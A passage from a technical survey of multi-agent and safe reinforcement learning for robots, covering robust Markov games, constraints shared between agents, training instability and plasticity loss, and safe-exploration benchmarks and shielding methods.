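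Robust Markov games have been harder to solve. Each player wants a policy that does well under the worst transition probabilities within some distance ρ of the estimated ones, to protect against the sim-to-real gap. But the worst case of an average differs from the average of the worst cases. In Wang's example, one joint action leads to a state worth 0 and another to a state worth 1, and an adversary may move up to half of the probability to a worse state. The worst cases are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25 if the two actions are equally likely. Averaging the transitions first gives each state a probability of one half, so the adversary can move all of the better state's probability to the worse one, and the result is 0. A robot therefore can't simply treat its partners as part of an averaged environment.

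Wang avoids the problem by drawing a batch of samples for one joint action at a time and letting every player learn from the same batch. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

S × A* × H⁵ × D⁴ / ε⁴

where S is the number of states, A* the largest individual action set, H the number of steps, ε the permitted error, and D the smaller of H and 1/ρ when all players use the same ρ. An earlier bound for the same model was S × H³ × D / ε² times the number of joint actions. The new bound isn't always the smaller one. With ten robots, 5 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is about 24 times smaller. At ρ = 0.1 it is about 5 times larger, and it takes twelve robots to tip the balance back.

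Two other recent results extend such guarantees beyond games small enough to represent as tables. Gai and Shi handle very large state spaces, provided that each agent's average transitions and rewards are linear in known features. They define the uncertainty around the averaged transitions, which avoids the difficulty in Wang's example by changing the problem being solved. With a simulator that can be sampled at will, their bound grows with the ninth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 512. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, allow more general function classes and learn from direct interaction. Their bound depends on a coefficient that measures how hard the game is to explore, rather than explicitly on the number of states or joint actions, so it is informative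 only when that coefficient is small. None of these theorems covers twelve robots that each run PPO with a neural network.

### Safety limits that belong to nobody

A minimum distance between two drones depends on both of them, unlike a speed limit, which applies to each robot separately. Giving each drone a private limit that guarantees the joint one can rule out most of the safe positions. Suppose two drones fly in a corridor 10 metres long and must stay at least 2 metres apart. Of all possible pairs of positions, 64% are safe. The best fixed split keeps one drone in the first 4 metres and the other in the last 4, which permits only 16% of pairs, a quarter of the safe ones. The drones can never swap ends, even when swapping would be safe. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a joint cost divides neatly only if it is a sum of costs that each agent causes alone, and that collision avoidance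 doesn't meet this condition.

Some limits can be divided among agents. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, study agents that don't affect one another's states and share only a cap on a total, such as buildings that draw power from one grid. The agents still have to agree on how much each should contribute. Without coordination, the agents in the study met the cap only by postponing their demand for power indefinitely. Having neighbours average their Lagrange multipliers fixed this by giving every agent roughly the same penalty for using power. This model might fit robots that share a charging station's supply, but it doesn't fit robots that share an aisle, because one robot's movements change what the others can do.

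The usual argument for Lagrange multipliers fails for limits that don't divide. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that strong duality need not hold for cooperative teams whose members randomise independently. For example, two robots must carry a long shelf together through aisle A or aisle B, and they earn 1 point if they pick the same aisle. To limit disturbance to packers, neither robot may use either aisle in more than 60% of runs. If the robots share a coin toss, they match every time and stay within the limit. If they choose independently, they do best when each picks A 60% of the time, which makes them match in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of runs.

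The multipliers don't capture this difference, because for any fixed multipliers some single pair of actions is best, and independent robots can carry out a fixed pair just as well as coordinated ones. The dual problem therefore has a value of 1, while the true optimum is 0.52. Chen and colleagues' bound on how far the learned policy may violate its limits includes this gap, which longer training doesn't remove. They also constructed one case in which the multiplier method always produces an unsafe policy while a method without multipliers converges to the best one, and another in which the multiplier method performs better.

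*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that strong duality holds for partially observed teams if the set of permitted joint policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. A shared coin toss allows such mixtures. A warehouse operator could provide the same shared randomness by broadcasting a random number to all the robots, which may be one of the cheapest safety measures available.

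Credit assignment matters for penalties as well as rewards. In an example from *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), three robots carry a load towards an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty for the near collision, their corrections conflict and they deadlock. *SafeDiSTL* instead calculates how strongly each robot's action influenced the safety margin and sets the penalties in proportion. If the violation grows by 0.3 and the influences are 4, 1 and 1, the penalties are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which still average 0.3. The calculation needs a differentiable model of the motion. It also measures only the size of each robot's influence, so a robot that pushed hard away from the obstacle can receive as large a penalty as one that pushed towards it.

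### What multi-agent constrained policy optimisation guarantees

Agents that each make a sensible change can produce a bad result together. If two robots usually wait at a junction, each may correctly calculate that going more often would help, but after both update, they crash. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that such conflicts arise even in fully cooperative games. Its method updates the agents one after another, so that each accounts for the changes already made.

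Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) added safety limits to this scheme in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. In their algorithm, MACPO, the agents update in a random order. Each agent makes a small update that keeps its own cost within its limit, as CPO does for a single agent, and that is also small enough not to push the other agents over their limits. They proved that the team's expected reward never falls and that every agent's expected cost stays within its limit at every round of training.

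The proof rests on this bound for each agent i:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes)

Here ν = 4γM / (1 − γ)², M is the largest cost advantage of any action, and each policy change is measured by the KL divergence in the state where it is largest. With γ = 0.99 and M = 0.1, ν is 3,960. If a robot is 1 unit below its budget and its own update is predicted to leave its cost unchanged, the twelve robots' policy changes can total at most about 0.00025. If each robot's policy changed by 0.01, the allowance for error would be about 475, well above the maximum total cost of 100 in the CPO example.

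The theorem also relies on several assumptions:

- All agents share one reward, and each sees the full state.
- The team starts from a policy that meets every limit.
- The program knows the exact advantages of all actions, for reward and for cost.
- Each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. Others can affect it only later, through the states they bring about.

The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks. If the state includes both drones' positions, a cost for being too close can apply one step after the moves that brought them together.

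The practical version replaces the exact calculations with sampled estimates, restricts the average policy change instead of the largest one, and uses linear approximations of the limits. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can break a limit, in which case the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The strict guarantee therefore holds only for the idealised procedure.

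MACPO restricts only an expected discounted total, so it permits individual collisions, just as a single-agent CMDP does. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues nevertheless list it among methods for limits that hold at every step. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, criticise existing methods for restricting only expected totals. Their own method enforces limits in every state and takes account of states from which a violation is already unavoidable.

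### Equilibrium when everyone has limits

When agents have different aims as well as safety limits, the natural target is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its reward without breaking its own limits, given the others' policies. In the generalised form in Li and Azizan's title, each agent's permitted choices can depend on what the others do. For example, a robot can't enter a doorway that another is blocking.

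Such equilibria can be numerous and unfair. Suppose two companies' robots share a charging station that supplies at most 10 kilowatts, and each company wants as much power as it can get. Every split that uses the full supply is an equilibrium, because neither company can take more without breaking the limit. This includes 5 and 5, but also 10 and 0. A learning algorithm could therefore converge to an equilibrium that leaves one company's robots uncharged.

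Kushwaha and colleagues describe algorithms for computing constrained Nash equilibria as "not well-developed", and those that exist cover special cases. Li and Azizan's method is for cooperative games. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues treat constrained potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. They show that strong duality fails here too, so they avoid multipliers. Their algorithm solves a separate CMDP for each agent and then adopts the change that brings the largest improvement. It provably reaches a Nash policy and explores safely while learning, but only when the states and actions fit in a table and episodes have a fixed length. Another approach treats one car as the leader and has it plan around the other's likely response, which requires deciding which car leads. No general learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach a constrained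 Nash equilibrium when independent companies' robots share a building, use neural networks and have no common reward.

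## Experiments on training stability

Theory shows that value learning can diverge, but not how often training fails in practice. Researchers have to measure the failure rate by training the same agent many times with different random seeds. Many studies have used too few runs to tell a real improvement from chance variation between seeds.

### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much (p = 0.0016) that they could have come from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but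 not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Settings affected scores at least as much as seeds did. On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged 2,201 points with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. On average, updates changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, so the usual clipping range and learning rate probably didn't suit it. Three public implementations of TRPO, with networks of the same size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. The best algorithm also depended on the task. DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah to TRPO's 1,255, but only 31 on a swimming task to TRPO's 214.

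Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how many runs a fair comparison needs. They ran each algorithm 100 times on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent just under two hours of play to learn each of 26 games. For one algorithm, the median score from five runs differed from the median of all 100 by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's average lead over a rival. Reliable medians on this benchmark needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers had often assumed were enough.

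Comparing algorithms that were tuned unequally can mislead as badly as using too few runs. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls that SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Atari 100k, but that Rainbow performed much better once other researchers tuned it properly.

### How far apart runs are today

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of PPO runs failed on one of these tasks, swinging up a pendulum. At that rate, an engineer who trained three agents would have a 34% chance of seeing no failures, and one who trained five would still have a 17% chance.

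The usual error bars can hide such failures. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score zero. The mean is 560 with a standard error of about 37, which makes the result look precise, although no run scored near 560. The standard error also shrinks as runs are added, while the risk of a failed run stays the same. The standard deviation is misleading here too, because the range within one standard deviation of the mean, about 190 to 930, excludes every failed run.

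Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. In their supervised-learning tests, the gap was at most 5%. On 21 tasks that all the algorithms could learn to some extent, it averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which also learns a model of its environment. Over the last 100,000 steps, the gap was 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC, so it didn't arise only because some runs learned sooner than others. The comparison leaves out the hardest tasks, including the 17 of 48 on which even TD-MPC's 95th percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

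An algorithm that scores higher does not necessarily perform more consistently across runs. On five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th percentile run scored well above DQN's 95th percentile run on average, but the gap between good and bad runs was similar for both algorithms (14% and 17%).

The consequences of this spread between training runs depend on where the agent learns. In a simulator, an operator can train ten agents, discard the failures and retest the best one, though this takes more computing. If the agents learn on physical robots, each failed run happens on the warehouse floor.

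### Settings and current practice

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tests how quickly uncertainty falls as seeds are added. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because an occasional run learned nothing useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

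In *CRAX*, tightening the PPO clip from 0.3 to 0.1 also reversed a ranking of algorithms on a pushing task. Three algorithms' rewards rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a fourth. Results at 0.3 alone would have favored the wrong algorithm for that task.

Engineers can't always predict which setting will matter most. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers methods that learn from fixed datasets. The learning rate had the most influence for every algorithm on 54 Atari environments, but the most influential setting varied on 57 continuous-control environments. For one imitation-learning method, it was usually the learning rate, but on several tasks it was the action horizon. An engineer who tuned only the learning rate could miss the main cause of poor results on those tasks.

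Results can depend on software options that are easy to overlook. In many Atari games the player has several lives, and one option determines whether losing a life ends the episode. Castro found that this option can change DQN's reported performance considerably. It is off by default in two popular libraries and on in two others, so two teams could get different scores from what they believe is the same experiment.

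Reporting remains poor in at least one applied field. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 prominent papers from 2018 to 2025 on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. Of these, 38 gave no sign of repeated training runs, 21 reported no hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), and 28 did not show that training had levelled off before it stopped. These figures may not hold for other fields. Reinforcement learning specialists do repeat their runs, but some of the recent studies of instability described below use only three to five seeds.

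### Measuring plasticity loss

Plasticity loss may have caused some of the failed runs. Klein and colleagues define it by comparing two networks with the same optimiser and training budget, one trained on all the tasks in order and a fresh one trained only on the latest task. Plasticity loss is the first network's final error on the latest task minus the second's. A positive value means that the fresh network did better. The value can be negative, because training on earlier tasks sometimes produces features that help with later ones.

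An agent that learns continuously has no clear boundary between tasks, so researchers often test a copy of its network. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) add a random offset to each of the network's predictions and train the copy for a fixed number of steps to match the new targets. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes, so if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The test measures how well the network can fit arbitrary changes, which may not be the changes its task requires.

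Other measures look for symptoms inside the network:

- **Dormant neurons.** A neuron's score is its average activation, ignoring sign, divided by the average for its layer. If four neurons average 2.0, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer's average is 1, and only the last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.1. A neuron that is stuck at its maximum output is just as useless, but this measure misses it.
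- **Effective rank.** This counts how many independent directions the network's features use to a meaningful extent. Suppose the strengths of four directions, called singular values, are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Covering 95% of their total takes all four directions, so the effective rank is 4. If the values become 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the rank falls to 1. Different states then look almost alike to the final layer.
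- **Parameter and gradient norms.** These are the overall size of the weights and of the signal that changes them. Weights often grow steadily in networks that lose plasticity, while gradients may explode or vanish.

Klein and colleagues recommend that every study report the norms and the curvature of the loss. They leave out dormant neurons and low rank because they suspect that these are late effects of problems that would show up earlier in the norms.

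### From moving targets to growing weights

Klein and colleagues combine these separate findings into a possible causal chain. It starts with large, moving targets, which arise when an agent improves and expects more reward. Most value networks learn by minimising squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the error. If the network predicts 10, the gradient at the output has size 2 for a target of 11 and size 180 for a target of 100. Large errors therefore produce large and erratic updates, which make the weights grow.

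Large weights tend to make the loss surface more sharply curved, so a step of the usual size is more likely to overshoot. They can also push neurons into ranges where their output barely responds to the input. They may let one direction dominate the features, which lowers the effective rank. The network then fits new targets less well, which can produce more large errors.

Henderson and colleagues found that rescaling rewards could have a large effect on DDPG, even though multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. In their experiments, multipliers below 0.01 stopped DDPG from learning on HalfCheetah. Layer normalisation changed the effect, which suggests that the problem lies in how the network trains. Clipping rewards keeps the training targets small, but it can also discard information. For example, with a clip at 1, a robot receives the same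 reward for a delivery worth 1 point as for one worth 1,000.

The later steps are less certain. Klein and colleagues present the chain as a hypothesis, and some of the experiments below don't fit it.

### Resets at high replay ratios

The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. The original DQN used 0.25, and SAC normally uses 1. Raising the ratio gets more training out of the same experience, which is useful when experience is hard to collect, as in driving. Beyond some point, however, performance often gets worse.

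In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on the agent's earliest experience, which they called primacy bias. Their remedy was to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers periodically while keeping the replay buffer. The agent forgets what it learned but can relearn it quickly from stored data. SR-SPR, a later agent, trained successfully on Atari 100k at replay ratios up to 16, or 64 times DQN's. It fully reset its final layers and partly reset the earlier ones, using

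new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × fresh random weight

with α at about 0.8. An old weight of 2.0 and a fresh one of 0.1 give 1.62, so most of what the layer has learned survives.

PPO has no replay buffer to relearn from, so a full reset can erase what it has learned. Partial resets work better for PPO, provided α is well tuned. Full resets are also a problem on physical robots because the policy performs poorly immediately afterward. The operator would have to retrain a copy offline while the old policy kept controlling the robot.

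High replay ratios probably aggravate plasticity loss rather than cause it. Klein and colleagues point out that an ordinary Double DQN agent loses plasticity on the Atari games Phoenix and Space Invaders even without a high replay ratio. Overfitting to early samples may not be the main problem either. Hussing and colleagues traced the damage to value estimates that diverge when the agent bootstraps from actions that are missing from its data and whose values it overestimates. When they scaled the critic's features to a fixed length, agents that had first trained heavily on a few early samples did as well as agents that had not. Limiting the size of the features should not have fixed the problem if overfitting had been its only cause.

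### Dormant neurons and sequences of tasks

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons in DQN agents grew as they trained on Atari games, and that this growth accompanied plateaus in performance. Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives any neuron whose score is below a threshold new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron can then start learning again without suddenly disturbing the network's output. ReDo substantially improved DQN, mainly in games known to produce dormant neurons, but helped SAC less on control tasks.

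Dormant neurons also appeared when agents learned from a fixed dataset, where the bootstrapped targets changed but the inputs did not. Sokar and colleagues therefore attributed dormancy more to changing targets than to changing inputs. Elsayed and Mahmood disagree, arguing that a network can handle new targets by changing only its last layer, whereas new inputs may force it to relearn its features.

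Continual-learning tests remove the agent and impose the changes directly. In Dohare and colleagues' Continual ImageNet, a network learns to distinguish one pair of image classes after another, drawn from 1,000 classes. Other tests scramble the pixels or reassign the labels at intervals. Because the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, a steady decline in performance suggests a problem with the network rather than the tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of each neuron's usefulness and reinitialises a small share of the least useful ones. It worked well on simple problems and some simulated robot tasks, but tracking every neuron at every update takes a lot of memory and computing.

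These tests show that plasticity loss can occur without reinforcement learning. They can't show how much plasticity loss contributes to an agent's poor performance, because reinforcement learning agents also face sparse rewards, poor exploration and training data that depend on their own behaviour.

### Why larger networks often do worse

Larger networks usually perform better in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning they often do worse unless engineers take special measures. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of network size from that of changing data by training image classifiers of several depths and widths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks learned well. When the experimenters periodically shuffled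 the labels, shallow networks partly recovered after each shuffle, but deep ones collapsed. Gradients also shrank in the larger networks, but only when the labels changed.

The same pattern appeared in PQN, the value-learning algorithm with layer normalisation and no target network. On two Atari games, only shallow networks scored well. Deeper ones had more dormant neurons, lower effective rank and vanishing gradients. All the networks used layer normalisation, so it did not prevent the collapse.

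Two changes largely stabilised training. Multi-skip connections send the image features directly to every later layer, which gives the error signal a short path back. The Kron optimiser uses an estimate of the loss surface's curvature to adjust the size and direction of each step. With both changes, PQN improved on 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%, and PPO improved on 84%, with a median gain of 31%. Each Atari result is an average over only three seeds, so the score on any single game is unreliable, but gains on 90% of games are very unlikely to be due to luck. Kron requires more computation per update.

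The Kron optimiser helped even with SimBa, an architecture built for scaling that already has layer normalisation and skip connections. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues enlarged SimBa on difficult control tasks, performance fell with its usual optimiser and rose with Kron (five seeds).

These results conflict with part of the proposed chain, in which gradients explode and the loss surface is sharply curved. The failing deep networks had vanishing gradients and almost no measured curvature. The curvature measurement may be partly at fault, because it sums over all directions and negative values can cancel positive ones. More likely, "plasticity loss" covers at least two failures, one in which updates are too large and another in which they barely reach the early layers, so a remedy for the first may not help with the second.

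### Learning from noisy sensors

Most of these experiments used simulators with perfect sensors and motors. Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents on three simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, a running quadruped and a simpler two-legged runner. They compared plain SAC with versions that used layer normalisation, full resets every 200,000 steps, or both. They ran each version at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8 with five seeds, and reported its results at the best ratio.

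Mild observation noise badly hurt plain SAC on the two harder tasks. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as one would expect if plasticity loss makes an agent give too much weight to early, noisy data. But the advantage did not grow with action noise, and on the humanoid all four versions performed similarly at the highest level of observation noise.

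On the quadruped, most runs that learned nothing had also lost almost all their plasticity. On the simpler runner, noise left networks more plastic on average, and the more plastic networks scored slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept those agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. Because of this difference between the two tasks, a high plasticity score can't be used as a general sign of healthy training.

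The immediate cause of the worst failures was instead that plain SAC's value estimates diverged under heavy observation noise on the quadruped. Training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing such divergence matters more for SAC than preventing overfitting to early samples. The experiments used only three tasks and five seeds, so this finding is a reason to monitor value estimates during training but not yet a general rule. Monitoring is easy because an engineer who knows the largest possible reward can calculate the largest possible value and stop any run whose estimates go far beyond it.

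### Remedies that help in one place and harm in another

The same remedy can give opposite results on different tasks or with different algorithms. The first, third and fourth rows of the table come from the survey by Klein and colleagues.

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, effect on scores | SAC on the DeepMind Control Dog tasks | MetaWorld, where it did harm |
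| Layer normalisation, effect on spread between runs (Tanaka and Mahmood) | PPO | SAC, where the spread mostly stayed the same or grew |
| Recycling dormant neurons | DQN on Atari | PPO, where other regularisers did better |
| Categorical losses | Most tasks tested | Phoenix and Alien, where squared error did much better |
| Resets combined with layer normalisation (Bordne and Biedenkapp) | SAC with noisy actions | SAC with noisy observations, where resets alone did better |

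Layer normalisation helps in the Dog tasks but does harm in MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. This may be partly because training becomes unstable in different ways. The Dog tasks require the agent to control 38 action dimensions at once, and they produce exploding gradients, which layer normalisation restrains. In MetaWorld, growing weights are the more prominent symptom. This difference could explain why layer normalisation helps less in MetaWorld, but not why it does harm.

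Unlike DQN, PPO does not keep learning from old data, so it may lose plasticity in a different way. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) reports that how random the agent's actions are significantly affects plasticity loss in PPO. A comparison of remedies could therefore be misleading if one of them also changes how much the agent explores.

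Categorical losses turn value estimation into classification over bins. In the simplest version, a target of 2.3 becomes a 70% probability for the bin at 2 and 30% for the bin at 3. The gradient stays bounded however wrong the prediction is, which should break the proposed chain at its second step. That would explain why these losses usually help, but not the results on Phoenix and Alien. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite an earlier finding that on Atari the advantage over squared error depended on random noise in the actions. The benefit may therefore come partly from less overfitting to noisy targets.

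### Why the symptoms don't identify the cause

Dormant neurons often accompany low scores, and there are at least three possible explanations. Dormancy could prevent learning. A bad policy could cause dormancy, since a robot that keeps circling a pillar sees the same few images, which leave many neurons inactive. Or something else, such as an unsuitable learning rate, could cause both the dormancy and the low scores.

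Experiments that change one symptom have weakened some explanations. Lee and colleagues used an optimiser that seeks flatter regions of the loss surface. The optimiser reduced curvature, but resets earned more reward even though they left curvature much higher, so curvature can't be the only cause. Gülçehre and colleagues found that, in agents trained on fixed data, the link between effective rank and performance depended on the learning rate and the type of neuron.

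A successful remedy doesn't establish what caused the plasticity loss, because most remedies change several things at once. A reset, for example, shrinks the weights, revives dormant neurons and can change which actions the agent tries. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms mathematically and proposes a remedy for one of them, the gradual weakening of gradients. The derivation shows how plasticity loss can arise under its assumptions. Better scores with the remedy would be consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

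Plasticity injection, another method by Nikishin and colleagues, comes closer to a clean test. It freezes the network's final layers and adds two identical new sets of layers, one trainable and one frozen, with the frozen output subtracted:

Q(s) = old layers(s) + new trainable layers(s) − new frozen layers(s)

At first the two new terms cancel, so only the agent's ability to learn changes, not its estimates or behaviour. If its scores then rise well above those of an untreated copy, lost plasticity was limiting its performance. The test can't show whether dormant neurons, large weights or something else caused the loss of plasticity.

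A decisive experiment would need two parts. The first would test whether the damage comes from changes in the inputs or in the targets. Researchers would record everything one agent saw during training, then train new networks on the recording under all four combinations of input order (original or shuffled) and targets (moving or fixed). They would then compare each network with a newly initialized one on the final data.

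The second part would change one symptom at a time. Researchers would stop an agent midway through training and make four identical copies of it and its replay buffer. They would revive dormant neurons in one copy, shrink the weights in another, use plasticity injection in a third and leave the fourth unchanged. All three treatments can preserve the agent's initial behaviour, though shrinking the weights requires layer normalisation to cancel the change in scale. They would also need to induce each symptom in healthy agents and see whether learning suffers.

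Researchers should repeat the test on the Dog tasks and on MetaWorld, where the existing results conflict. If a treatment cut the share of failed runs from 30% to 10%, detecting that effect reliably would take about 60 runs per group. Four groups on each of two tasks would need about 480 runs, and inducing the symptoms in healthy agents would add several hundred more. Most studies use far fewer runs, but Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments with PPO and SAC alone took 11,800.

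## Experiments on safety limits and misspecified rewards

An agent can train stably and still be unsafe, so researchers have to measure safety violations separately from reward. They take most of these measurements in simulators, where a robot can hit an obstacle thousands of times without hurting anyone.

### How the benchmarks keep score

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the model for later suites, measures how well agents stay within safety limits during and after training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 environments, each of which reports reward and cost separately. The environments rearrange their objects at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

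Goal is a typical navigation task. A simulated robot earns reward for driving to a marked spot, which then moves somewhere else. The robot can drive through hazard zones in its way, but in the original suite each step inside one adds a cost of 1. Experimenters usually set the cost budget at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, this would allow 2.5 seconds in a hazard zone in every 100, so a policy can stay within the budget and still enter hazard zones in every episode.

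Ray and colleagues recommend scoring an algorithm on the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the average cost over all of training. The training average matters most for robots that learn in the physical world. Suppose two algorithms both reach a cost of 25 per episode after 10,000 episodes, but one averaged 30 during training and the other 60. Their final policies look equally safe, but the robot that averaged 60 spent 300,000 more steps in the hazard zones.

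Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* after support for some of its software ended. They added new robots, camera-only tasks and team tasks, and ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. Besides hazard zones, the robots face pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. In one task, Circle, the highest reward comes from following a circle that runs partly outside the permitted area, so reward and safety conflict by design. They also changed the physics of two of the old robots that shook too much, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable.

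*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) provides nine environments drawn from operations research instead of robotics. Operations research is the mathematics of planning and scheduling, used in energy systems, supply chains and chemical plants. In a warehouse, such problems are closer to deciding when twelve robots should charge than to steering one of them.

### Constrained learners against plain PPO

Ray and colleagues ran PPO and TRPO without any constraint to check whether doing the task well would automatically produce safe behaviour, and found that it did not. They then tested versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier, as well as constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. Achiam, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of CPO, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against it. According to Ji and colleagues, the likely cause is that CPO relies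 on mathematical approximations that occasionally produce a bad update.

A more recent comparison found the opposite. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, tested CPO and Lagrangian PPO on ten control tasks with five seeds each. At the end of training, CPO was safer on nine tasks and equally safe on the tenth. The table gives the average return for five of the tasks, with the share of safe episodes in brackets. The shield in the second column is Goodall's method.

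| Task | Shield | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation round one obstacle | 32.2 (100%) | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Navigation, obstacle in a harder place | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Navigation, irregular safe area | 4.7 (100%) | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

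A method designed to respect limits broke them in every episode on two of these tasks. This may be partly because of how violations were counted. A Lagrangian method aims to keep the average cost under a budget, which a policy can do even if it briefly clips the obstacle on every trip, but Goodall counts an episode as unsafe if it contains any violation. The method may also have been poorly tuned. Either way, the two studies don't support a general ranking of CPO and Lagrangian methods, and an engineer should decide how to measure safety before choosing an algorithm.

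Neither set of results gives a count of violations during training for all three kinds of learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for PPO with and without a Lagrange multiplier. In its simulated town, an agent must reach a goal without entering a military zone or running into pedestrians. Both versions of PPO learned the task. A shielded agent had 87% fewer violations than plain PPO and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian version, which implies that the multiplier removed only about a quarter of plain PPO's violations. The experiment used one map and ten seeds, but the result fits the theory, because a multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over budget.

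### What a simulated cost leaves out

The simulator tracks the exact position of every object and penalizes the agent for every violation, whereas a real robot has to detect its own near misses. Designers also choose the penalty for each event, so the score depends on how they weigh a nudged vase against a collision with a pillar. In Goal, the robot drives out of the hazard zone and continues, but an operator whose robot injured a packer would stop the whole fleet.

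The benchmark's largest omission is people. Its gremlins move, but they don't step back, get angry or reach across a robot's path to grab a box. Ray and colleagues expect human interactions to be too hard to simulate well, so they expect training to shift to the real world. Their benchmark can't test the part of the problem that worries them most. A low cost on Goal is evidence that an algorithm can learn to keep out of marked areas, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to operate safely in an aisle shared with people.

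### A shield that learns its own model

Most shields need a model of the environment before training starts. Goodall's shield learns most of its model from experience. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error. The margin is wide where the robot has little data and shrinks as it collects more.

Before each action, the program predicts where the action would take the robot and what would happen if a simple fallback controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. If the whole predicted path, including margins, stays in the safe area and ends in a region where the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely, the agent may act. Otherwise the fallback acts. The policy trains on imagined trajectories inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without moving the robot.

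By the end of training, the shielded agents committed no violations on any of the ten tasks, but the effect on reward varied greatly. On the easiest navigation task, the shielded agent's return was about 2% below the best. With the obstacle in a harder place, its return was a third lower than Lagrangian PPO's, but the Lagrangian PPO agent hit the obstacle every time, so much of the gap comes from having to go around it. On the irregular safe area, the shielded return was 4.7 with a standard error of 6.4, so the agent may not have learned the task at all. On the pole task, CPO's return was about five times the shielded agent's and it stayed safe in 98% of episodes, so CPO would be the sensible choice for an operator who could tolerate the pole falling in one episode out of fifty.

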